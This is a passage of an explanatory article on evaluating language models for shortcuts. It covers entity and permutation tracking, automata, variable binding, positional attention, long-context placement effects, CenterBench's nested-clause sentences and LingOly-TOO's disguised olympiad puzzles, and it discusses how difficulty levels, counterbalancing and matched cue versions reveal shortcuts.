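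The repairs matter because a weak model could leave out the hat for many reasons, but erasing the tag would help only if the tag was the cause. The tag was usually the cause for the first two kinds of item. Returned objects also require the model to get the order of the two instructions right, which Tang and colleagues say is probably why their repair rate was lower. Llama's 50% repair rate on these items means little, since its 1% failure rate corresponds to between two and four items out of 300.

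The three kinds are not equally fair tests. Someone told to remove a hat from a box that has no hat might reasonably assume that the writer mistyped the number, and take the hat out of Box 3. The instructions for the returned peach can be read only one way, and Llama 3.1 70B almost never failed there. The case for global removal is strong for CodeLlama but weaker for Llama 3.1 70B, which can evidently override the tag when a later instruction puts the object back. The best evidence for global removal is the 27% failure rate with two pills, where the box number makes clear which pill to remove.

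The researchers probed the models with prompts that had no worked examples, and neither model did well on the hardest level in that format. After seven operations, Llama got 26.4% of boxes right and CodeLlama 1.4%. The study explains how the models produced those correct answers, but Llama's much better scores with two examples could depend partly on another mechanism. In CodeLlama, some effects of removal on neighbouring boxes largely disappeared when the prompt contained examples. But in most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models tested, with or without examples, removing an object from an unrelated box still lowered the object's rank.

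### Parity in permutation tracking

The operations in the boxes test name the objects they affect, so a model can find the answer in the text. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small language models to give the order of three or five objects after each step in a sequence of 100 rearrangements. The input specifies only which position moves where, so the models can't find the answer in the text.

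Every rearrangement is either even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of two-object swaps to produce. The parity of the final order is easy to find, because it is odd only when the number of odd rearrangements in the sequence is odd. Parity rules out half of the possible orders, leaving 3 of 6 for three objects and 60 of 120 for five. A model that computed only the parity and picked at random from the remaining orders would score 33% with three objects and 1.7% with five, however long the sequence.

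The trained models used one of two methods. Some combined neighbouring rearrangements into one, then combined the results, and so on through the layers. Each layer doubles the number of steps covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps (2⁷ = 128). Others worked out the parity in their early layers and combined the remaining information in a similar way. In these models, the researchers found attention heads that picked out the odd rearrangements.

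Both kinds of model were almost perfect on sequences up to about the training length, and their accuracy fell steeply beyond it. Difficulty levels within that range would not have distinguished them, because both would have scored near 100%. Li and colleagues told the methods apart by scoring parity separately on longer sequences. In models of the first kind, accuracy on the full order and on its parity fell below 98% at the same length. In the parity models, accuracy on the order fell at shorter lengths than accuracy on parity, so at some lengths they gave wrong orders that still had the right parity. The models without the parity step generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity models did.

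Which method a model learned depended partly on chance. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, and changing only the order of the training data could change which one a model learned. Pythia models that had already been trained on ordinary text mostly used the first method, but switched to the parity method if the researchers first trained them to predict parity. Two models with the same design and score can therefore fail in different ways.

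Li and colleagues leave open whether models use these methods on natural language. In the boxes test, Tang and colleagues found no sign of such a build-up through the layers. They suspect it is unnecessary because each operation names the objects involved.

### Exact methods with a limited range

Methods that skip the step-by-step work are possible for a very wide class of tasks. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied finite automata, which are systems with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. If q_t is the state after step t and σ_t is the input at that step, then

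q_t = δ(q_(t−1), σ_t)

where δ is the rule. Applying it literally takes T steps for T inputs. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than T, so it cannot give each step its own layer.

Liu and colleagues proved that for every finite automaton and every length T, there is a transformer that computes all the states exactly, with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of T. It combines the effects of neighbouring inputs, as in the first of the two methods for permutations. For many automata, the number of layers need not grow with T. For example, a switch that each input either flips or leaves alone needs a single layer, which counts the flips and checks whether the total is odd. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is harder. Liu and colleagues proved that no fixed number of layers is enough for this at every length, given a standard conjecture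 in complexity theory and limits on the network's width and precision.

These are statements about what a transformer could compute, so Liu and colleagues also trained transformers on 19 automata with sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences. The models could not have memorized the answers, because there are vastly more possible sequences than they saw in training.

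The switch shows how such a score can mislead. In training, each input had a 50% chance of being a flip, so a sequence of 100 inputs almost always had between 35 and 65 flips. When the researchers changed that chance, accuracy fell even though the sequences were the same length or shorter. They think the network counts the flips correctly but has learned which totals are odd only for totals it has seen. If so, a 100-input sequence with 80 flips is a separating item, but levels based on length would group it with one that has 50 flips because both have the same number of steps.

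Accuracy also fell on sequences longer than those in training. A recurrent network, which applies the rule one step at a time, stayed at 100% in both tests. So did a transformer trained to write out each intermediate state and attend mainly to recent text.

Writing out the steps does not always extend the range so well. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that one-layer transformers can learn to track states by writing out steps, but how far this works beyond the training length depends on the task's algebraic structure. It works far beyond that length for one class of tasks, but only up to a constant multiple of it for another.

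Changing the architecture is another option. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports that a transformer with added recurrence gave the right order of five objects after 256 swaps in 97.3% of cases. A standard transformer scored 0.85%, about chance for 120 possible orders. The recurrent model's accuracy fell to 55.7% after 512 swaps.

### When an accurate method counts as a shortcut

Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if it needs far fewer layers than the task has steps, even if it is always right. They connect this to the usual meaning of the word by pointing out that a network may learn only part of an exact method, as with the flip counts, and then fail as it would with any other shortcut.

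Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that differing from the human method should not count against a model. They call the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever it solves a task differently from people "mechanistic chauvinism". They instead judge competence by whether the method is robust and general. By this standard, a network with an unusual but general procedure for addition can add, but one that looks up memorized sums cannot, because it has no method for sums it hasn't memorized.

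By this standard, waiting for the question before gathering the facts is not a shortcut, since it doesn't force a wrong answer. Global removal is a shortcut, because it must fail when there are two pills unless another signal corrects it. The parity step is harder to classify. It is a correct part of the calculation, and the models that used it were nearly perfect within their training range, but the whole method tended to fail sooner on longer sequences.

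Every method fails on some items, just as people lose track of long sequences of swaps, so a failure matters only on items the score is supposed to cover. Ordinary texts often contain two objects with the same name, or an object that someone takes away and later brings back, so a test of entity tracking should cover both. Test makers could instead define the skill as tracking in worlds where every object is unique and no removed object returns. Global removal would then be a legitimate method, but the score would be little evidence of how the model reads ordinary text.

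A failure on such an item does not by itself show which method a model uses. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models did well until the researchers forced detours on them, and the street map reconstructed from one model's routes looked little like Manhattan. The study concluded that the models had no coherent map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate representation of the intersections and streets inside one of these models. On unusual routes, the signal for the taxi's current position became weak, and signals for other intersections interfered with it. The model made far fewer illegal turns when the researchers strengthened the correct signal or removed the interference, which showed that it had a map but sometimes lost track of the taxi's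 position.

Erasing the tag in CodeLlama provided evidence that the model's failures alone could not. Evaluators often have no access to a model's activations, but they can examine the rules used to generate their test. The rules for the boxes test exclude items with duplicate objects, impossible removals or returning objects, which are the three kinds of item that exposed global removal.

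## Following chains of variables: a shortcut that made harder items easier

Repeating the starting state gives the right answer for boxes that nobody has touched, so a model that relies on this shortcut does best at the easiest level. Other shortcuts work more often on items with more steps, so a model that uses one scores higher at harder levels, the opposite of what an evaluator looking for shortcuts would expect. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) recorded such a case in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, where they trained a small transformer to work out the values of variables in short computer programs.

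### The task

Each program has 17 lines. The first 16 each define a variable, named by a single letter, as either a digit or another variable from an earlier line. The last line names one variable, and the model must give its digit. A shortened example of the same form has seven lines:

```
1  k = 4
2  m = k
3  t = 7
4  r = m
5  w = t
6  h = w
7  #r:
```

A model is meant to answer by following the chain. Line 4 sets r to m, line 2 sets m to k, and line 1 sets k to 4, so the answer is 4 after three steps. A model could also get 4 by ignoring the question and giving the number on line 1. If the last line asked for h instead, the chain would lead through w and t to 7, also in three steps, but the shortcut would still give 4. Both questions belong to the same level, but only the one about h is a separating item.

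The levels run from one step to four. Programs also contain distractor chains, which don't lead to the answer, such as t, w and h when the question is about r. Line 1 always assigned a digit because there was no earlier variable to refer to. Each later line had a 30% chance of assigning a digit and a 70% chance of extending a chain. The generator chose which chain to extend with a probability proportional to the cube of its length, so a chain of three was 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. It chose the variable to ask about with the same weighting, then discarded programs to make the four levels equally common.

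The cubic weighting was meant to block a different shortcut. In earlier versions of the task, models could find the answer by taking the value of the longest chain, whatever the question was. The weighting produced programs with several long chains, so that rule no longer worked well.

Wu and colleagues trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 of these programs and tested it on 49,000 others. The model was never trained on ordinary text or code.

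### Three phases of training

In the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit. Its accuracy was about 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy then jumped to 56% and stayed near that level until about step 14,000.

During this middle phase, the model mostly gave the number on line 1, or the one on line 2 if that line had a number. It was right more than 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. A rule based only on these two lines can't always be right, because when both contain a number, the lines alone don't determine which one the question needs.

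Later in training, accuracy rose sharply again and ended above 99.9%, regardless of how long the chain was or which line held the answer. Five more runs with different random starting values went through the same three phases. Wu and colleagues also trained a model on data that left out 10% of the possible pairings of variables and digits. It did about as well, so memorized pairings do not explain the result.

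### Why longer chains scored higher

In the middle phase, the model did better on longer chains than on one-step programs. A chain that starts on line 1 has the most lines in which to grow, and the cubic weighting increases this advantage. The digit at the start of a long chain therefore tended to be on line 1 or 2, the lines the shortcut used. In a one-step program, the digit is on the queried variable's own line, which could be anywhere. The shortcut's success rate, g_k in the level-profile formula, thus rises with k, and so does the accuracy of a model that relies on the shortcut.

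Made-up numbers show how the choice of grouping can hide the rule. Suppose that a test has 100 one-step programs, 20 of them with the answer on line 1, and 100 four-step programs, 80 of them with the answer on line 1. Leaving aside lucky matches between digits, a model that always gives the number on line 1 gets these results:

| Level | Answer on line 1 | Answer on another line | All programs |
|---|---|---|---|
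| One step | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 20% |
| Four steps | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% |

The model appears to do best on the hard programs when results are grouped by chain length, but when they are grouped by the answer's position, it scores either 100% or 0% in each group. A model that followed the chains, with a 97% chance of success at each step, would score 97% on one-step programs and 89% on four-step ones. An evaluator who treated falling accuracy on longer chains as the sign of a shortcut would therefore suspect the model that follows the chains instead of the one that uses the shortcut.

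Accuracy that rises with difficulty does not prove a shortcut either. *SpatialChain* (2026), a test of vision-language models (models that take both images and text), compares 385 questions about one spatial relation with 509 that chain several. Accuracy averaged 1.9 percentage points higher on the chained questions. But for the two models that the study most associated with shortcuts, accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly. The study attributes the result to models having more difficulty seeing each relation in the picture than combining the relations.

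### The early rule inside the final model

To find out how the finished model got its answers, Wu and colleagues made a copy of each program with a different digit at the start of the queried chain. Like Oh and Demberg with the boxes, they then used activation patching, which meant copying activations from the run on the altered program into the run on the original and checking whether the model gave the new digit.

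When the starting digit was on a later line, the information generally moved along the chain, passing through the right-hand sides of the chain's lines in layers 6 to 9 and reaching the queried variable by layer 10. When the digit was on line 1 and the chain had at least two steps, the information went straight to the colon at the end of the program in the first layers. From the middle phase to the end of training, patching the activations at that colon changed the answer in over 80% of these programs. The model used the line-2 rule only early in training.

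Wu and colleagues conclude that the model built its general method on top of the line-1 rule and overrides that rule only when the rule would give the wrong answer. Their evidence is less complete for four-step programs, where they could not trace the information past the second link of the chain.

Once the model was over 99.9% accurate, grouping the test programs by chain length or answer position could no longer reveal the rule, but changing the length of the programs did. On programs of 2 to 25 lines, the model stayed accurate when the answer was on line 2 or later. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. One possible reason is that the digit on line 1 was always exactly 64 characters before the final colon in training, so the model may have learned a distance rather than a line number.

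The researchers also tried chains of up to 13 steps. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was beyond the first two lines. When the answer was on line 1 or 2, in the programs that the shortcut had once made easy, accuracy fell as the chains grew. An average over all positions would make this look like a general difficulty with long chains.

### Position as an address

The line-1 rule doesn't use the question, but a model can also use positions to answer the question correctly, whatever order the items are in, if the list is short. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a small transformer trained only on text. Each prompt listed coloured shapes, assigned an item to each shape and asked for the item that went with a colour. For example, if the list is "red circle, green triangle" and the prompt assigns item A to the triangle and item B to the circle, the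 item for red is B.

The model was trained on lists of up to eight shapes and made no errors on them, but its accuracy on longer lists averaged 37.2%. Patching showed that it relied almost entirely on position. In the example, the model maps the word "red" in the question to the first place in the list of shapes. Separately, it maps the word "circle" in the list of items to the first place. It then gives the item whose place matches the one for red, without ever representing the circle as red.

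Buzeta and colleagues shuffled the pairs during training to stop the model from memorizing positions. Shuffling rules out a shortcut such as "take the first item", but not this one, which works in any order. Longer lists can distinguish this shortcut from the intended solution because they contain positions the model has not learned to use.

The researchers then continued training with pictures of the shapes in place of the text list, and later with a mix of both. Accuracy on long text lists rose to 69.5%, although no training example had more than eight shapes. The model now copied the colour into its representation of the shape, or used the shape as the key, so it matched content instead of positions. Buzeta and colleagues suggest that pictures force this change because a shape can appear anywhere in an image, so its location doesn't help with the task.

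Pictures also make the input longer, and the extra length alone might have helped. To check this, the researchers spread out the text lists with meaningless filler tokens. Training on these lists raised accuracy to 57.5% without pictures and 83.6% with them. However, the paper's appendix describes filler training, plus an extra exercise in matching colours and shapes, as preparation for the picture stage. Some of the 12-point advantage of picture training over filler training could come from that preparation.

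Large pretrained models rely less on position. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) examined nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of facts such as "Ann loves pie". With 20 groups of names and objects, position alone controlled the answer only near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of the behaviour, and the models also matched words or used a direct pointer to the answer. Buzeta and colleagues found the same kind of mixture in Alibaba's Qwen models. The ratio of content-based to positional signals was 1.82 in Qwen 3 and 2.46 in its vision-language version, but in two older generations the difference was only about 0.1.

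Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, compared the two methods on tasks with the same number of steps. In the number task, the model reads a number, moves back that many places, and repeats this until it reaches a letter. In the letter task, each pair of letters names the next pair to look for. A small transformer learned the number task one level at a time, starting with one-step chains, but learned all four levels of the letter task at almost the same time. The four levels therefore formed a scale of difficulty only in the number task.

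Urrutia and colleagues then added irrelevant symbols, which made the inputs longer without changing the number of steps. The letter model stayed above 90% on inputs up to 53 times the training length, while the number model barely generalized to longer inputs. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, all without extended reasoning, showed a similar gap on one-step versions of the tasks. With 100 symbols, all three scored below 10% on the number task and above 65% on the letter task. Grouping results by number of steps would have put all of these one-step items at the easiest level.

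### Moving a problem within a long context

Position also affects accuracy when the task does not require the model to count places. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school mathematics problem either at the end of a long prompt or in the middle, and filled the rest with other text. The problems were the same in both conditions, so the number of reasoning steps did not change. These are the results with about 64,000 tokens of other mathematics problems and their solutions as filler:

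| Model | Problem at the end | Problem in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 0% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | 8% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (about 60,000 tokens) | 98% | 98% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% |

The effect depended on the filler. With news and encyclopedia text, MiMo-v2-Flash did slightly better on items in the middle than on items at the end. With unanswered mathematics questions, even DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped by 22 points. Four newer models, including GLM-5.1, also lost 16 to 56 points when items were in the middle of such questions, depending on the model and the prompt length.

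The models could still solve the problems. In prompts of 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models to within four points of their usual accuracy with the problem at the end. Two copies in the middle helped less. When the problem was placed among unanswered questions, MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy was 22% with one copy in the middle, 70% with two, and 98% with one in the middle and one at the end.

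When the target question was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the correct answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that what they call sensitivity to position may partly be confusion between the target question and the others. Each condition had only 50 problems, so small differences could be due to chance, but drops of 88 or 94 points are far too large to be sampling error.

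The researchers also audited 11 established long-context benchmarks. None of them varied position, filler and length together for reasoning tasks, although tests in which a model only has to find a fact in a long text often vary the fact's position. In a benchmark built from natural documents, the evidence stays wherever the original writer put it. If questions with more steps happen to draw on different parts of a document than questions with fewer steps, differences in accuracy between levels could come from position.

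### Varying position independently of level

Counterbalancing fixes this by placing the answer, or the facts that lead to it, in the same range of positions equally often at every level. Test makers do the same when they shuffle multiple-choice options, because some models favour a particular letter.

In the variable programs, the starting digit of a four-step chain can stand no later than line 13, since the chain needs three more lines. A counterbalanced test could therefore put the starting digit on each of lines 1 to 13 equally often at all four levels. The line-1 rule would be right in 1/13 of the programs, and in about a tenth of the others by a lucky match of digits:

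1/13 + (12/13 × 1/10) ≈ 17%

If the baseline were 17% at every level, the rule could not make the profile rise or fall. Accuracy for each answer line would still show whether a model uses the rule. Program length should also vary, because the finished model's line-1 rule failed only when the length changed or the chains were longer than those in training.

For questions that combine several facts, *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports that accuracy depended on the absolute positions of the two supporting documents in the prompt, but hardly on the distance between them. When one document was in a favourable position and the other in an unfavourable one, accuracy fell towards the level of the worse position. Suppose a third of all positions are unfavourable and the test maker places each fact at random. The chance that at least one fact lands in an unfavourable position is then 33%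 with one fact, 56% with two, 70% with three and 80% with four. Accuracy would fall as the number of facts rose, even if combining more facts were no harder.

Random placement of each fact is therefore not enough, and the evaluator has to compare questions whose worst-placed facts are in similar positions. *GRADE* (2025) similarly groups questions by number of steps, from two to five, and by how hard the least accessible piece of evidence is to retrieve. Among questions with the same number of steps, harder retrieval lowered accuracy. A table with levels in the rows and the position of the worst-placed fact in the columns would separate the effect of level from the effect of position.

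## Nested clauses and disguised languages: the same level with and without the cue

The meaning of words can also give away an answer. Language models learn from their training text that dogs chase cats and that *balıkçı* is Turkish for "fisherman", so they can sometimes answer a question about grammar or reasoning from what they already know. To measure how much a model depends on such knowledge, researchers make two versions of every level, one with the cue and one without.

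### Comparing gaps instead of slopes

Invented scores for two models show why the second version helps:

| Model | Version | Level 1 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | With the cue | 90% | 60% |
| A | Without the cue | 90% | 60% |
| B | With the cue | 95% | 85% |
| B | Without the cue | 85% | 35% |

If half the items at each level contain the cue, both models average 90% at level 1 and 60% at level 6, so their level profiles are identical. Model A makes more mistakes on harder items whether or not the cue is present. Model B's gap between items with and without the cue grows from 10 points at level 1 to 50 points at level 6, because it does well on hard items only when the cue is present.

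As with separating items, the gap at each level equals the share of items on which the model used the shortcut, if the shortcut is always right with the cue and always wrong without it. Statisticians call a gap that changes with the level an *interaction* between cue and level.

The calculation also assumes that the skill succeeds equally often in both versions, which matched pairs are meant to ensure. If removing the cue also makes an item harder in some other way, the gap includes that extra difficulty.

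### Nested clauses in CenterBench

"The cat that the dog chased meowed" has one clause nested inside another. Each further clause adds a noun and a verb, as in "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed." The reader has to pair nouns and verbs from the inside out, so the last noun goes with the first verb.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) introduces CenterBench, a test built from 360 sentences with nested clauses. It has six levels, from one nested clause to six, with 30 plausible and 30 implausible sentences at each. One implausible sentence is "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail." A model that ignores the grammar and gives each noun its usual verb would be right about the cat and the dog, but here it would wrongly answer that the mailman delivered mail.

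The test has 9,720 questions, six for each noun. They cover what the noun did, who acted on it, how many entities the sentence mentions, what "the entity that was chased" did, what led to the noun's action, and what followed from its involvement.

Madhusudan and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, at first without extended reasoning. Average accuracy fell from about 80% at level 1 to between 24% and 52% at level 6, depending on the model. The models did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences at levels 1 and 2. From level 3 they did better on plausible sentences, and by level 6 the average gap was more than 9 percentage points.

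The published scores for each model allow a closer look. These are averages over the three models, with the gaps calculated before rounding:

| Level | Who did what, plausible | Who did what, implausible | Gap | Gap on the other four questions | Gap on all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 96.3% | 2.3 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 84.4% | 69.8% | 14.6 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 78.1% | 56.7% | 21.4 | 4.5 | 10.1 |
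| 4 | 72.0% | 41.1% | 30.9 | 2.8 | 12.1 |
| 5 | 66.8% | 36.6% | 30.2 | 2.9 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 60.4% | 31.9% | 28.4 | 2.7 | 11.2 |

The gap grows up to level 4 and then stays about the same. Most of it comes from the two questions about who did what. At level 1 the gap could only be small, because the models got nearly all of those questions right in both versions.

Madhusudan and colleagues also report much larger median gaps of 26.8 points for Claude, 22.6 for Gemini and 14.6 for DeepSeek. They describe each figure as the median of 36 gaps, one for every combination of level and question type. If so, at least 18 of Claude's 36 gaps must be 26.8 points or more. That is hard to reconcile with the published scores, where Claude's average gap on the other four questions was close to zero at most levels.

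Each median is more likely the difference between the median of all the plausible scores and the median of all the implausible scores. This difference can be much larger than the typical gap. If a model scores 20, 70 and 80% on three plausible sets and 20, 40 and 85% on the matching implausible ones, the two medians differ by 30 points, but the median of the three gaps is zero. The average gaps in the table are a better guide to how much plausibility helped.

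### Which questions showed the gap

The models correctly answered questions about what a noun did 78.8% of the time for plausible sentences and 51.2% for implausible ones. On questions about who acted on the noun, they scored 74.6% and 59.5%. Knowing which verb usually goes with a noun helps directly with both kinds of question. The gap between plausible and implausible sentences was only 1.8 points for questions about "the entity that was chased", perhaps because they don't name a noun that the models could associate with a verb.

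The gap reversed for questions about consequences, where the models answered 14.8% correctly for plausible sentences and 20.4% for implausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that familiar associations misled the models when they had to trace a chain of events.

The heuristic baseline makes this doubtful. In every sentence, the correct answer is "none" for exactly one noun, because nothing follows from the last event. A model that always answered "none" would get 180 of the 810 consequence questions right in each version. That is 22%, which is higher than the three models' average on either version. The reversal may reflect how often the models answered "none" in each version rather than how well they traced events.

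### What else differs between the versions

The two sets of sentences have the same grammatical structure but different words. GPT-4 wrote the plausible ones. For the implausible ones, Claude Sonnet 4 listed typical actions for each noun, and a program then gave every noun the verb of the next noun in the sentence. As a result, the plausible sentences contain many short, common verbs such as "saw" and "followed", while the implausible ones contain phrases such as "lane-split past" and "took food orders from". The language-processing software that the researchers used for scoring lacked forms of some of the verbs, including "neigh" and "strafe".

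Long and unusual verb phrases could make a sentence harder even for a model that relies only on grammar, and each additional clause adds another such phrase. Suppose a model handles each clause correctly 95% of the time in plausible sentences and 90% of the time in implausible ones. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of sentence is then 5 percentage points with one clause and 20 with six (0.95⁶ − 0.90⁶ = 0.74 − 0.53), even though the model never uses the shortcut.

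The real scores fit this pattern fairly well after level 1. On the questions about who did what, accuracy on implausible sentences was 83% of accuracy on plausible ones at level 2 and 53% at level 6. The loss per clause was between 9 and 13% at every level from 2 to 6, with no steady rise. The widening gap is therefore weak evidence that models switch from grammar to associations as sentences get deeper.

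Madhusudan and colleagues answer some of these objections. They say they changed word associations on purpose, because a sentence's plausibility depends in large part on how often its words occur together. The implausible events are odd but possible, and a model that worked out the grammar should score the same on both versions. They considered keeping the nouns of the plausible sentences and giving them implausible actions, but finding enough suitable verbs was too difficult.

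Their reply covers how often a verb occurs with a noun, but not how rare or long the verb is. A fairer comparison could undo the swap in the implausible sentences. "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted" would become "The horse that the elephant trumpeted at neighed", which is plausible and has the same words.

Swapping the verbs removes a helpful cue and also adds a misleading one, because each noun's typical verb is still in the implausible sentence but attached to a different noun. The gap between plausible and implausible sentences therefore combines the help from the first cue with the harm from the second. A third version, with verbs that suit all the nouns equally well, would separate the two effects.

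The scoring may also have slightly favoured the plausible sentences. The researchers checked their automatic scores by hand and corrected about 1% of them, mostly for incomplete answers to the question of what a noun did. They describe this check only for the plausible sentences. That question is one of six types, so the corrections could have raised its score on plausible sentences by about 6 points, compared with a gap of 27.6 points.

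### Wrong answers that fit the shortcut

Particular mistakes are stronger evidence for the shortcut. In one level 6 sentence, a bicycle orbited an ambulance and the ambulance cycled around a train. When asked what the bicycle did, Gemini's reasoning mode answered "cycled around", which is what bicycles usually do.

In a level 4 sentence, a police officer photographed a teacher, and the teacher read rights to a mailman. Gemini's reasoning mode was asked who read rights to the mailman. Its written reasoning had the photographer taking the photographs, the police officer reading the rights and the teacher lecturing. It then concluded that nobody had read rights to the mailman and gave no answer. Madhusudan and colleagues treat this as a refusal to report an odd relationship, but the model had already misread the sentence by pairing the nouns with their usual verbs.

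Because of the swap, an evaluator knows in advance which verb the shortcut would produce for each noun. The evaluator could therefore measure a model's use of the shortcut by counting how often its wrong answers contain that verb, without needing differently worded sentences for comparison.

### Reasoning modes

Extended reasoning raised accuracy a great deal, but it reduced the gap for only one of the three models. These are averages over all six questions at level 6:

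| Model | Plausible | Implausible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.5% | 38.7% | 12.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 79.2% | 74.6% | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.2% | 24.3% | 11.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 62.5% | 49.5% | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.0% | 31.0% | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 68.7% | 53.3% | 15.5 |

Claude's gap on the questions about who did what fell from 37.9 points to 2.7. DeepSeek's average gap widened, but without reasoning it had scored under 20% in both versions on the two hardest question types, which left little room for a gap. With reasoning, it scored 51.4% and 34.3% on them. The wider gap therefore doesn't mean that reasoning made DeepSeek rely more on associations. Gaps are difficult to compare between models, or between levels, when some scores are close to zero or 100%.

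### People and "good enough" reading

People don't always work out the full grammar of a sentence either. In 2002 the psychologist Fernanda Ferreira and colleagues described "good enough" reading, in which people settle for a rough interpretation that serves their purpose. Someone skimming "The dog was bitten by the man" may think the dog bit the man.

Madhusudan and colleagues ran a pilot study with 24 volunteers on levels 1 to 4. Each person read one sentence and answered six questions about one of its nouns. Accuracy on the plausible sentences was 83% at level 1, 67% at level 2, 39% at level 3 and 72% at level 4. People did equally well on plausible and implausible sentences at level 1, better on plausible ones at levels 2 and 4, and better on implausible ones at level 3. The researchers contrast this with the models, which did consistently better on plausible sentences, and say the human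 pattern fits research on good-enough reading.

The pilot is too small to support the contrast. Each percentage comes from three people reading a single sentence, or 18 answers in all, so one unusually hard sentence could explain the low score at level 3. If people rely on good-enough reading, they should also do better on plausible sentences, as the models did.

A larger study would help in interpreting the models' gap. If the intended skill is to understand sentences as well as people do, the gap should be compared with the human gap at the same level. If the skill is to report exactly what a sentence states, however odd, errors from relying on plausibility count against a model even if people make them too.

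### Olympiad puzzles in disguise

Linguistics olympiads are contests in which school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. A language model may already know the language, in which case it can translate without working out any rules.

In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed this cue by changing the spelling in 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. They replaced the letters of each language with other letters from the same language. They also replaced the language's name with "Language X" and removed hints about where people speak it.

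Swapping letters at random could have made a puzzle unsolvable. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" has four forms, and the last vowel of the word before it determines which one is correct. The researchers therefore wrote separate rules for each problem that kept related sounds together. Inspect Evals' *LingOly* page, part of a collection of AI tests from the UK government, prints the disguised Turkish puzzle. These are three of its words beside the original Turkish, with hyphens added before the endings:

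| Meaning | Turkish | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| nameless | isim-siz | ıpır-pıb |
| endless | son-suz | pöl-püb |
| cashless | para-sız | seme-pib |

In both columns, the vowel of the ending depends on the last vowel of the word before it, so a solver can find the rule in the same way. Knowing Turkish no longer helps much once the language is disguised. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the disguised problems and confirmed that the same steps solved them.

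The benchmark has up to six disguised versions of each problem, for a total of 6,995 question-and-answer pairs. The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, while the highest score on the disguised ones was GPT-5's 48%. Inspect Evals also found lower scores on the disguised problems when it ran three older models in June 2025. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 35.8% on the originals and 19.6% on the disguised versions.

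The olympiad sorts its problems into five difficulty levels. On disguised problems, GPT-5 scored 81% at the easiest level and 31% at the hardest. Because the languages were disguised at every level, familiarity with them can't explain this fall, which instead reflects how hard the problems were to solve.

How much scores dropped when a problem was disguised depended on the language. Averaged over the models, the drop was 59 points for the Japanese and Finnish problems and 57 for an Italian one. At the two hardest levels, it was significantly larger for languages with more speakers. Khouja and colleagues suggest that a model guesses when it can't solve a hard problem, and guesses better in a language it has seen more often. This is the interaction that CenterBench was designed to detect, and here the disguised and undisguised versions come from the same problem.

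### Is the drop due to lost knowledge?

Some problems and their answers may have been in the models' training data. To check whether memorized answers caused the drop, Khouja and colleagues tested four models on five new problems that the olympiad had not yet published online. All four still did worse on the disguised versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 25% to 15%, and o3-mini from 10% to 8%.

They also removed the examples needed to solve the problems. GPT-4o still got 8% of answers right on the original problems and 2% on the disguised ones. Some of the correct answers were direct translations into Welsh, a language GPT-4o could already translate into.

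Unfamiliar spelling could also hurt a model by changing how it splits words into tokens. The researchers tested this on Aya 23, a multilingual model, by making it read the foreign words one letter at a time. Its score on disguised problems fell from 5.0% to 3.5%, so its usual tokenization wasn't holding it back. But its score on the original problems also fell, from 8.7% to 5.3%, which halved the gap between the versions. With scores this low, the experiment can't rule out that tokenization causes part of the drop in better models.

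People also find the disguised versions slightly harder. In a randomized trial, 172 people each tried one of six easy problems, in either the original or the disguised spelling. The average score was 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the disguised versions. The participants had never learned the languages, so the disguised versions were probably harder because the words looked odd or lost their resemblance to English.

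The paper gives two estimates of how much the models' scores dropped on the same six problems. Its appendix reports an average drop of 12.8 points, about twice the human drop. The main text reports 8.6 points for all models and 5.8 for reasoning models, the latter about the same as for people. By the main text's estimate, the disguise revealed no extra reliance on prior knowledge in reasoning models, at least on easy problems. About half of the human participants scored no better than guessing, and their trial didn't include harder problems, where prior knowledge seemed to matter most.

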